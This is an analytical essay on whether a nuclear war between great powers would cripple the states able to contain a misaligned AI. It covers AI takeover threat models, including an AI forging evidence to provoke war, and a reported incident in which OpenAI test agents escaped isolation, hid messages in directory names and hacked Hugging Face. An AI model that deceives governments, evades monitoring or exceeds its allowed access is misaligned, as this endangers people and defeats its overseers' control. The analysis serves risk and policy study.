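# Whether crippling governments and armed forces would leave a misaligned AI unopposed

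## The argument that a crippling war would leave an AI unopposed

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. Researchers worry that a sufficiently capable one could take power from humans and keep it, which they call AI takeover. Most proposals for preventing or reversing a takeover rely on governments, which make laws and control intelligence services and armed forces. A war between great powers could wreck those institutions. In some accounts of takeover, such a war would therefore leave a misaligned AI unopposed, and an AI able to plan ahead might try to start one.

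Lists of risks more often treat war and AI takeover separately. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list both loss of control over AI and great-power war, and rate several possible AI policies by how much of each danger they would bring. The argument about a crippling war instead treats war as a cause of AI takeover.

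Containment means finding an AI that acts outside human control, limiting what it can do, and shutting it down or keeping it from spreading. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, uses the word more narrowly and counts neutralising the threat as a separate task. The wider sense suits the question about war better because a war could disrupt either task. State capacity is a government's ability to make decisions, carry them out, and use force across its territory. It does not guarantee containment and may not always be needed for it. A government with a large army may not know which computers the AI is running on, and an engineer at an AI company may be able to switch a system off without any government's help.

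In nuclear strategy, a counterforce strike is a nuclear attack on military targets, chiefly the other side's nuclear weapons. A countervalue strike is a nuclear attack on cities and industry. A decapitation strike is meant to kill leaders or cut their links to their forces.

Suppose that an AI has copied itself out of its developer's control and runs unnoticed in rented data centres in a dozen countries. Two nuclear powers are in the middle of a crisis, and the AI feeds each of them forged evidence that the other is about to attack. One of them strikes first, hitting the other's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports, and the bunkers and relay stations through which its leaders command their forces. The other strikes back at the same kinds of targets with what it has left. Both countries lose most of their command systems and much of their armed forces. Many people die, but most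 cities, power stations and factories are still standing, and so are most of the AI's data centres. The argument is that nobody would then be able to find the AI and shut it down.

This scenario does not require a government to let a machine decide whether to launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a strong case that no government will. Leaders do not give away the most important decision they could face, US law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. But the commentary also argues that AI makes a nuclear war between humans more likely through arms racing, deception, miscalculation, and new weapons that could cut the time for a decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. Workshops at RAND, a US research organisation that works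 on security policy, considered another path, in which an AI with no connection to the launchers advises the humans who control them on whether to escalate. An AI could therefore plausibly raise the risk of war by forging evidence in a crisis, but it is much less plausible that it could control how large the war would be.

### The four premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The capacity to contain an AI lies chiefly in states.
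2. A great-power war would destroy most of that capacity.
3. The AI's own means, such as chips, electricity, network links and human helpers, would survive the war better.
4. The people left could not stop the AI, or would not try.

Policy writing on AI emergencies gives some support to the claim about states. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) say that within 48 hours of detecting runaway AI research driven by AI, the US federal government should halt development of the system, convene AI and national security experts, and secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who obtains them copy and run the model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report any incident to a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate.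 China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

But these plans and proposals are better evidence of who people expect to have the capacity to respond than of how much capacity exists. Gruetzemacher notes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI has begun operating outside human control. If states could do little about a rogue AI before a war, the war would not reduce their capacity much. The plans also do not leave everything to governments. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) directs some of its recommendations to AI developers.

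The two premises about war damage are in tension, because a larger war does more harm both to governments and to the power stations, chip supplies and repair crews that keep data centres running. Only a self-sufficient AI, one with enough machines and industry of its own to survive and multiply if every human died, could disregard the loss of human workers and suppliers. For any other AI, the war has to cripple the states but spare the economy. The scenario above meets that condition because its author can stop the missiles at will, which an AI that had tricked two frightened governments into a nuclear exchange could not do.

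The published dispute has mostly been about whether AI could cause human extinction, rather than whether the people left after a war could oppose it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American that his team began with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. The Existential Risk Observatory answers in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that whoever wants control need not kill everyone, only show strength and break the opponent's ability to resist. The Observatory is right about this, so people could survive a war and still be unable to oppose the AI. Being scattered across a continent would make them hard to wipe out, but it would also make it hard for them to find and destroy a guarded data centre. Whether they would fail depends partly on how much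 the AI still needs from them.

### Disaster as a step in published takeover stories

Wasil and colleagues include a short takeover story with the same structure, but the disaster is a pandemic. A company uses an AI to automate its AI research, loses control of the process, and keeps giving the system more computing power because the results are so good. The AI sets up a smaller system in a remote data centre outside the company's supervision. That system designs a new pathogen and releases it, disguising the release as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak. The pandemic disrupts infrastructure around the world, which reduces the government's ability to detect the rogue AI or respond to it. More pandemics and famine follow while the AI works on robotics and chip manufacturing to rebuild what it needs.

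They offer this as an illustration and call it "quite unlikely" on its own. They also mention that a more capable AI might begin by instigating a great power conflict. Replacing the pandemic with a war changes the argument. A pandemic kills people without directly damaging machines, although the machines will deteriorate later when nobody maintains them. Nuclear weapons destroy both at once, so finding the pandemic version plausible is no particular reason to accept the war version.

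*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), a story by an AI safety researcher, describes such a war. The story's AI, U3, is close to having a biological weapon that could devastate modern society. But the weapon would not reach the crews of nuclear submarines or pilots rushed into shelters, and the surviving forces might bomb U3's first factories. So U3 first gets the great powers to weaken each other. It plants messages that persuade the CIA that China will invade Taiwan in three months, and persuade Beijing that Washington is planning a strike on China's AI supply chains. Then it calls a US warship in the voice of a commander, with valid authentication codes, and orders an attack. Within two weeks the two countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles. U3 hopes for a full nuclear war, but officials have grown suspicious of how the fighting started, and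 the war does not escalate that far.

The next part of Clymer's story fits the four premises badly. Once the pandemic begins, the United States and China make an emergency treaty. Later their analysts search satellite data for suspicious encampments, and their forces bomb U3's sites with the few long-range missiles they still have. They also fire nuclear missiles at cities in Russia, whose government has surrendered to the AI. So U3 meets organised opposition from two states, even after a war it started to prevent this. It wins because it has hidden its real bases among decoys, and because its factories make new weapons while the old militaries cannot repair or replace theirs. Although Clymer was free to invent the outcome, he has the war weaken the opposition without ending it, and the nations dissolve mainly because of the disease. Clymer says that his guesses about such a scenario are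 probably far off, and a story can at most show that a set of steps fits together.

### Why the comparison is relative

It is tempting to reason that war weakens governments, governments are what stands in the AI's way, and so war helps the AI. The reasoning leaves out what the war does to the AI. Let H stand for humanity's capacity to contain the AI, and A for the AI's capacity to withstand containment. The human position relative to the AI's is then the ratio

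R = H / A.

If a war destroys a fraction h of humanity's capacity and a fraction a of the AI's, the new ratio is

R′ = R × (1 − h) / (1 − a).

The ratio falls only when h is larger than a, so war helps the AI only if humanity loses a larger share of its capacity than the AI does.

If H is 100 and A is 50 before a war, R is 2. A war that destroys 80% of H and 90% of A leaves H at 20 and A at 5, so R rises to 4. The human position relative to the AI's has doubled, even though four fifths of the capacity to contain anything is gone. If the war instead destroyed 90% of H and 80% of A, R would halve to 1.

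The arithmetic also shows that small differences in losses matter more when the destruction is severe. A gap of ten percentage points doubled the ratio in the first case. If the war had destroyed 20% of H and 30% of A, the same gap would have improved the ratio by only about 14%. Nobody can forecast the damage from a nuclear war to within ten points, let alone its effect on a capacity for containment, which is hard to measure. For the worst wars, the formula therefore helps identify which quantities matter but is a poor way to predict who gains.

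A war can also change the ratio without changing the outcome. Suppose that humans contain the AI whenever R is above 1. If R starts at 10 and a war cuts it to 2, the AI has gained a great deal but still loses. If R starts at 0.2, the AI would have won anyway, and the war adds unnecessary risk. The war decides the outcome only if it moves R across 1. Clymer's U3 is in the second position, or believes it is. It expects to defeat whatever its biological weapon leaves of the old militaries, even if they have not fought each other first, and starts the war as a precaution. Whether this is sensible depends on how much of A the AI puts at risk. An AI that caused the war could at least choose the moment and prepare for it, as U3 does by building and hiding its industrial bases in advance. An AI that merely happened to be running when a war broke out would have no such protection, and its losses could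 be far larger.

The formula has a more basic limit because some capacities are all or nothing. If 90% of an AI's chips stop running, it may carry on more slowly, but if they all stop, A is zero, and human weakness does not help the AI unless someone restarts the chips. Human capacities can also fall abruptly. To bomb a data centre, a government must know where it is, have someone with the authority to order the attack, and have an aircraft or missile that can reach it. If a decapitation strike left nine tenths of the bombers intact but nobody with the authority to send them, the government's ability to bomb data centres would fall close to zero, at least until a successor took command. Other methods of containment might be unaffected, since a technician can cut the power to a building without an order from the president.

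### Three meanings of "unopposed"

The claim that an AI would be unopposed after a war can mean that nobody would try to resist it. Survivors might blame the war on each other and not know the AI was there, or they might decide that resistance was pointless. The Existential Risk Observatory cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam. By the Observatory's figure, the bombing killed 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The example shows that a country can surrender after losing a small share of its people. But the Dutch commander-in-chief surrendered on behalf of an army that still obeyed him. A decapitation strike removes the people who could order a surrender as well as those who could order an attack, and it is not obvious that the remaining population would be easier to subdue.

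A weaker claim is that the AI would face opposition, but that it would be too feeble or divided to matter. Local commanders, police forces, companies and armed civilians might all act against the AI, but each would have only some of the information and weapons needed to stop it, and some might be fighting one another. The militaries at the end of Clymer's story are in roughly this condition. Evidence that people resist occupiers without a government to lead them would refute the claim that nobody would oppose the AI, but not this weaker claim, because even widespread resistance can fail to reach the machines the AI depends on.

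The remaining possibility is that adequate opposition forms too late. In the story by Wasil and colleagues, the pandemic helps the AI largely by making the government slower to notice it and slower to act. Delay matters because the AI becomes harder to stop over time. Shutting down an AI that depends on a few rented data centres may take a list of addresses and some cooperative staff, whereas an AI with its own power plants and armed robots would have to be defeated in a war. On this reading, the speed of a state's recovery matters as well as how much of its capacity survives the first day. A government that lost nearly everything but restored its chain of command within a month could be a greater danger to the AI than one that kept half its forces but took two years to find out who had attacked it. The AI would also have to recover during that time, and it too may have lost its suppliers.

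## What it takes to contain an AI, and which parts need a state

Much of the work of stopping a rogue AI needs no army or intelligence service. Someone has to notice that a system is doing things nobody asked for, find out whose system it is, and switch off the right machines. An AI company or data centre owner can often do this sooner than a government, because it owns the machines and keeps the records of what they do.

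Containment divides into eight tasks, and companies can carry out some of them alone:

| Task | Who can often do it without a government | When it takes a government, or several |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The AI company, or the victim of an attack | When the company hides the problem, or when many victims do not realise that their troubles have one cause |
| Attribute it | The AI company, from its own logs; private security firms | When the evidence sits in another company's records or in another country |
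| Decide to stop it | The AI company or the data centre's owner | When the owner refuses, or when stopping the AI would also stop hospitals or water supplies |
| Locate the hardware | The AI company for its own machines; a cloud company for those it rents out | When the AI runs on stolen or hidden machines that someone must search for |
| Cut power or network links | Data centre staff, a cloud company, an electricity or network operator | When a local authority or a court must compel the operator; several governments if the machines are in many countries |
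| Use force | Almost nobody lawfully, beyond a company's own guards on its own site | Local police for an undefended building, armed forces for a defended one |
| Coordinate across borders | Companies that operate in several countries, for technical measures | Several governments, for searches, seizures or attacks on one another's territory |
| Prevent a return | The AI company, by locking up the model and repairing the flaws it used | When stolen copies remain, or when rival companies must take the same precautions |

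Not every case calls for all eight. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between containing an AI at its source and stopping it when it tries to do harm. If an AI breaks into a company's network, the company can remove it from the network without knowing who built it or where it runs. The AI can then attack somebody else, until someone with access to its hardware turns it off. In July 2026 two companies did these two jobs separately, and for several days neither knew of the other's part.

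### Who stopped OpenAI's agents

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, running code and taking many steps in a row without a person approving each one. OpenAI had tried to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the test.

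The first signs came two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the software that supplied code packages to the test machines. By 26 May an agent had used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the people who led the security response in July did not know that the agents had built a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic took Artifactory down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, where they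 wrote messages in directory names.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers began on Saturday 11 July, and the company's own anomaly-detection software flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. To reconstruct the attack, they used AI systems to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused because safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran a freely downloadable model on their own hardware. They reported the attack to law enforcement, but at the time of the disclosure they still did not know which model was behind it.

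OpenAI found its agents on 19 July, when an alert about unusual use of credentials led staff to them. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff began stopping the test runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had driven most of the attack.

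Neither company credits a government agency with noticing, tracing or stopping the agents. The outside investigators also came from private organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study AI risk, worked at OpenAI for six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the weeks in which OpenAI's staff had missed or dismissed the warnings.

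The case is good evidence that companies can do most of the work of containment, but much weaker evidence that they will do it in time. Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) says the agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But by OpenAI's later timeline, nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the day staff began shutting down the runs. OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government inspector could have demanded this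 rule beforehand, but could hardly have applied it faster than the company's own engineers.

### How far the case resembles an AI that resists shutdown

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to solve the test, and no one has found evidence that they aimed to stay in operation. They ran on OpenAI's machines, so ending the test runs stopped them. An AI that planned to resist would try to copy its weights to computers outside its developer's control before anyone raised the alarm. OpenAI did not report any such copying.

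Several things the agents did would still help an AI trying to survive. They restored their communications within days of a clean-up that should have ended them. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and found that the attacker ran its operations from control points that moved themselves between public internet services. The agents also controlled part of OpenAI's infrastructure on the day OpenAI began to stop them. Agents with the same skills and a different goal would have been harder to remove, though nobody knows how much harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls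 the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

So the July case supports only the claim that private staff can stop an AI without a state's help while the AI depends on its developer's computers and the developer wants it stopped. We can infer little from it about an AI that has moved elsewhere or a developer that would rather keep it running.

### When the operator will not or cannot act

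A developer may have strong reasons to carry on, as the company does in the takeover story by Wasil and colleagues. Someone then has to overrule the developer, and in most countries only a government can lawfully do that.

After the July attack, Lieu and his fellow congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system that sabotaged a shutdown instruction, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths. Fines of up to $20 million a day would back the order, but Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry it out itself and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

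The bill's sponsors argue that the government currently lacks even the right to decide. They point to the Commerce Department's attempt to use export law against two Anthropic models. The department soon lifted the restrictions, according to the Russian technology news site CNews in *В США обяжут разработчиков устанавливать на ИИ-модели «стоп-кран»* (2026). Sceptics doubt a new law would help much in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified.

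An order to a developer also cannot reach copies the developer does not run. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs in data centres, on laptops and on phones, and says, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

Neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI, according to Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. If private firms did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system is running on known hardware. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid would also be a weak backstop, because many have their own generators or batteries, which kept data centres running in two recent events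 when they lost grid power. The paper adds that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

This finding concerns lawful action, but a frightened government may not wait for a judge. It could send soldiers to a data centre, have them shut down the generators as well, and defend the decision in court afterwards. Colgan and colleagues therefore show that the United States has prepared badly for a shutdown, but they don't show that it would be unable to force one.

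### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND tabletop exercise on this problem that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

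In the first turn, a huge cyberattack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from around the world. The players had to recommend a response before anyone knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motive was unknown, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories.

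What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

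The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. For the rest, the players had to wait until they knew who was responsible or risk a serious mistake.

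The Hugging Face attack nearly posed this problem in practice. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it could not say whose model had attacked it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. OpenAI resolved the question by checking its own records and admitting that the model was its own. If the records had been in Beijing, American investigators would have had to obtain them from a rival government or manage without them.

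A strong state may not be an obstacle to the AI if it blames the wrong party and uses its strength against another state. An AI could encourage that mistake by forging evidence. The weapons and intelligence services that a government could use to contain an AI also enable it to fight a war that would cripple the government itself. The exercise's players wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis, partly so that the two sides could cooperate against a rogue AI at short notice.

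The players were not confident when they correctly attributed the attack to the AI either. They described the US government's ability to shut down vehicles, robots and control systems as poor. The government would have to work through the companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate these machines, and many players noted that AI expertise is also concentrated in private companies. In all four runs, the players wanted to counterattack the AI but were unsure how. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. In two runs, they could not agree on whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because a crowd might wreck equipment needed for the response.

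The players formed these opinions within two hours, about a scenario whose designers had decided in advance how far the AI would spread. The exercise did not show a shutdown failing, even in simulation. It is stronger evidence about preparation, because experienced officials looked for a plan and did not know of one.

### An AI that has spread around the world

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, has also examined which technical tools the United States could use in a similar situation if it had to act alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that the AI has spread across the world or is about to, that it is an imminent, catastrophic danger to people and to the US government, and that it may be able to keep going without human maintainers. The options it covers are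 shutting down the internet, releasing specialised AI tools, and damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, which Vermeer thinks may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from copying itself further and make it harder for existing copies to coordinate. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately managed networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A small number of backbone companies connect the other networks. One method is to have all the backbone companies withdraw their announcements at once, which would make almost the whole internet unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same moment, and most of them are probably foreign. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

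The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, seems easier to control. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep local copies, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the names, but people would, so a shutdown might hurt the defenders more than the AI.

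The remaining method is to cut physical connections. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points, the buildings where networks meet, and companies have built or planned over 600 undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some of it. Whatever the method, the AI would remain on every machine it already occupied. People would have to organise without the internet to find and clean those machines, so a shutdown, like a war, would reduce humanity's capacity as well as the AI's.

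The specialised AI tools are more speculative. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would spread through the same systems and delete the rogue AI wherever it found it. A hunter might need so much independence to win that its makers could lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be computing power, because defenders could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI might have to steal capacity one device at a time. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, if anyone can build them. The people best placed to build them work at AI companies, so a war would affect this defence mainly through its effects on those companies and their data centres.

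Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable defence against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries and companies before a crisis, and above all preventing one. He deliberately leaves out local measures, including cutting power to data centres and dividing networks into isolated parts, but says they are likely to be critical to any overall strategy. An AI confined to a few dozen known sites would be easier to contain, because it would face all of those measures at once.

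### How much capacity a war could remove

Under Premise 1, the capacity to contain an AI lies chiefly in states. The argument about war also depends on an unstated assumption that this capacity is large. To see why that matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a particular AI requires all eight tasks and that each has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that all eight succeed is then about 43%. A war that halves the chances of reaching a decision and of using force successfully cuts the total to about 11%. Now suppose that the AI has hidden its copies so well that the chance of locating the hardware is only 10%. The total is then about 5% before the war and 1% after it. The war reduces the chance of success by three quarters in both cases, but humanity was very likely to lose to the hidden AI anyway. Real tasks are not independent, since a government that knows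 where the hardware is will find it easier to decide what to do. Still, if one necessary task is close to impossible, damage to the others has little effect on the chance of stopping the AI.

How much a war helps the AI therefore depends on where the AI is running. If it runs only on its developer's machines, engineers can stop it without soldiers, provided they notice and want to. If it has spread to hidden machines worldwide, Vermeer's analysis and the exercise suggest that even undamaged governments may have little chance of stopping it. States matter most between these extremes, when the AI is running at known sites and the operators refuse to act or have been locked out. In that case, a state could stop the AI with a court order, a police unit or a missile, so a war that removed all of these options would help the AI greatly.

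Defenders of the premise can reply that companies depend on states even when no official takes part in the response. Hugging Face's staff could work around the clock because they had electricity, working telephones and an employer able to pay them. Police kept intruders out of their offices, and courts would have enforced their contracts with suppliers. If a country lost its government, its security engineers might soon leave work to look after their families.

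The reply is right about tasks that take months or years, and preventing a return is the clearest example. OpenAI expects many outside models, including freely available ones, to match its own models' hacking ability soon, and no company can compel its competitors to guard theirs. Only governments can impose a common rule, and several would have to do so to cover the whole industry. Searching for hidden copies could also take long enough for a company to run out of money or staff.

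The reply is much weaker for a task that takes an afternoon, such as switching off known machines. Losing the legal order might even speed this up, because the delays that Colgan and colleagues describe come partly from the law, and a plant manager who expected no lawsuit could disconnect a customer at once. The AI also depends on the same public order. Its machines need electricity and protection from looters, and any servers it rents need a provider that stays in business. The collapse of order would favour the AI only if the people who could turn it off left or lost contact while its machines kept running, which backup power makes possible for a time.

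A state also doesn't have to be intact to supply what containment needs from it. A provincial governor with a loyal police force might be enough to contain an AI at a known address, even if the capital were gone. But if the AI were running at a hundred addresses in twenty countries, the governor could deal only with the sites in the province.

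## What a nuclear war would leave of governments and armed forces

After a nuclear war, a provincial governor could still send police to shut down a data centre if the governor, the police and a usable road to it had survived. Their survival would depend mainly on what the attackers targeted. A limited strike might hit only missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports. A larger strike would also hit the command centres from which leaders direct their forces, and a general war would hit cities and industry as well.

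Premise 2 is that a great-power war would destroy most of states' capacity to contain an AI. This is probably true of a general war, in the countries that fight it, but probably false of a strike on only missile fields and bases, at least in the United States. A strike that also hits command centres is harder to judge, because it would disable the top of a government but leave most of the rest intact. The harm to containment would depend on how well local authorities can act without orders.

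### Deaths from blast and fallout

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, collects casualty estimates from across the US government. It also considers what would happen to government itself, but not the effects on armed forces. Recent work on fallout uses much better weather data. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack on U.S. Nuclear Missile Silos?*, by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University, models such an attack. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks on China's New Missile Silo Fields* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) does the same for China.

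| Attack | Estimated deaths | Main assumptions | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 US missile silos | 340,000 to 4.6 million; average 1.4 million | One 800-kiloton warhead per silo; the winds of each day in 2021; four days of fallout | Scientific American |
| China's three new silo fields | About half of Beijing's 21 million people, in a bad case | One or two warheads per silo; people have warning and shelter indoors | Philippe and Stepanov |
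| US nuclear forces in the 1970s | Under 1% to 11% of the population, or up to about 20 million | First 30 days; the worst case needs large ground explosions, bad weather and no new shelters | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Soviet nuclear forces in the 1970s | Under 1% to 5% of the population | First 30 days; in most calculations, the US is retaliating | Office of Technology Assessment |
| One large city | 220,000 to 2.5 million | Detroit or Leningrad; depends on the weapons, the weather, the hour and the warning | Office of Technology Assessment |
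| General war, United States | 70 to 160 million | Thousands of warheads on military and economic targets; first 30 days; no mass evacuation | Office of Technology Assessment |
| General war, Soviet Union | 20% to 40% of the population | The US retaliates with what a Soviet first strike has left it; first 30 days; no mass evacuation | Office of Technology Assessment |

A warhead has to explode close to the ground to wreck a missile in a buried silo. The fireball sucks up soil and mixes it with radioactive debris, which the wind can carry for hundreds of miles. Most of the victims would be downwind, so the toll depends on the weather and on whether people there stay indoors. Philippe's lowest figure comes from the winds of 1 July 2021 and his highest from those of 2 December. He writes that deaths could double without warning or adequate shelter.

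In September 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American silos would kill about 800,000 civilians (Drell and von Hippel, 1976). The calculation assumed that people had extensive civil defences and used them. Some senators were sceptical, and the expert panel that reviewed the figures called for a fuller study, which became the 1979 report. That report concluded that more than a million people would die in either country even in the best imaginable case.

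The old figures for a general war are probably too high for a war today. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s and was recently about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The largest war scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) involves 2,000 warheads, and the report considers the use of about half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it. Still, 2,000 warheads could hit every large city in both countries several times.

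### Famine and the survival of the species

Smoke from burning cities could kill far more people than the explosions, because it might rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. The larger figure assumes 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, aimed at cities, and an end to international trade in food. About 360 million of those people would die in the attacks, and nearly all the rest would starve, most of them in countries that no weapon had hit.

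The same work also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect less soot and a milder outcome. Scientists remain divided, as Ross reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute because it reviewed existing research and ran no models of its own. It notes that the uncertainty grows at every step, from the choice of targets to the fires, smoke, harvests and behaviour of hungry people. A strike on remote silos would burn far less fuel than one on cities, so the famine estimates apply mainly to a general war.

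Some people would probably survive even the worst of these wars. Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that his team at RAND had concluded that an AI able to fire every warhead in the world would most likely fail to cause human extinction. Explosions over the most flammable places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. In RAND's survey of six catastrophic risks, Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues also judge nuclear war unlikely to threaten extinction, and they list disruption of governance among its consequences. Vermeer's finding doesn't establish whether any of the survivors would have a government, working telephones or enough food.

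### Government after a strike on missile fields

Philippe's average toll of 1.4 million is about 0.4% of the US population. Losses on that scale would be the worst disaster in the country's history, but most officials, soldiers and police officers would be alive and most of their buildings undamaged. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the consequences of such a strike "might be endurable". It expected money to keep its value and industry to continue outside the contaminated areas. It also thought the Soviet Union might suffer somewhat less than in the Second World War.

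Attacks on bomber bases and submarine ports would do more direct harm to towns. By the Office of Technology Assessment's count, a strike in 1979 on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would have put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the explosion, and a strike on the submarine base near Charleston would have put more than 200,000 at risk. These are local disasters, and neither would prevent a federal court in Chicago from ordering a company to switch off its machines.

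The government would mainly lose time and attention. Officials would have to move people out of fallout, decontaminate farms and cities, care for the injured, and prepare for another attack. Few would be free to investigate odd behaviour in a data centre. A strike of this size might give an AI a few weeks without scrutiny, but the state could still act against an AI that drew attention to itself.

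China could fare much worse from the same kind of attack. Its silo field near Ordos is relatively close to Beijing, and the wind often blows towards the city. Philippe and Stepanov find that about half of Beijing's inhabitants could die even if they had warning and stayed indoors. Senior leaders in bunkers would probably survive, but ministry staff and engineers at several leading Chinese AI companies live in the city. Depending on the weather, a strike on the silos could therefore cripple China's central government even if nobody intended to attack the capital.

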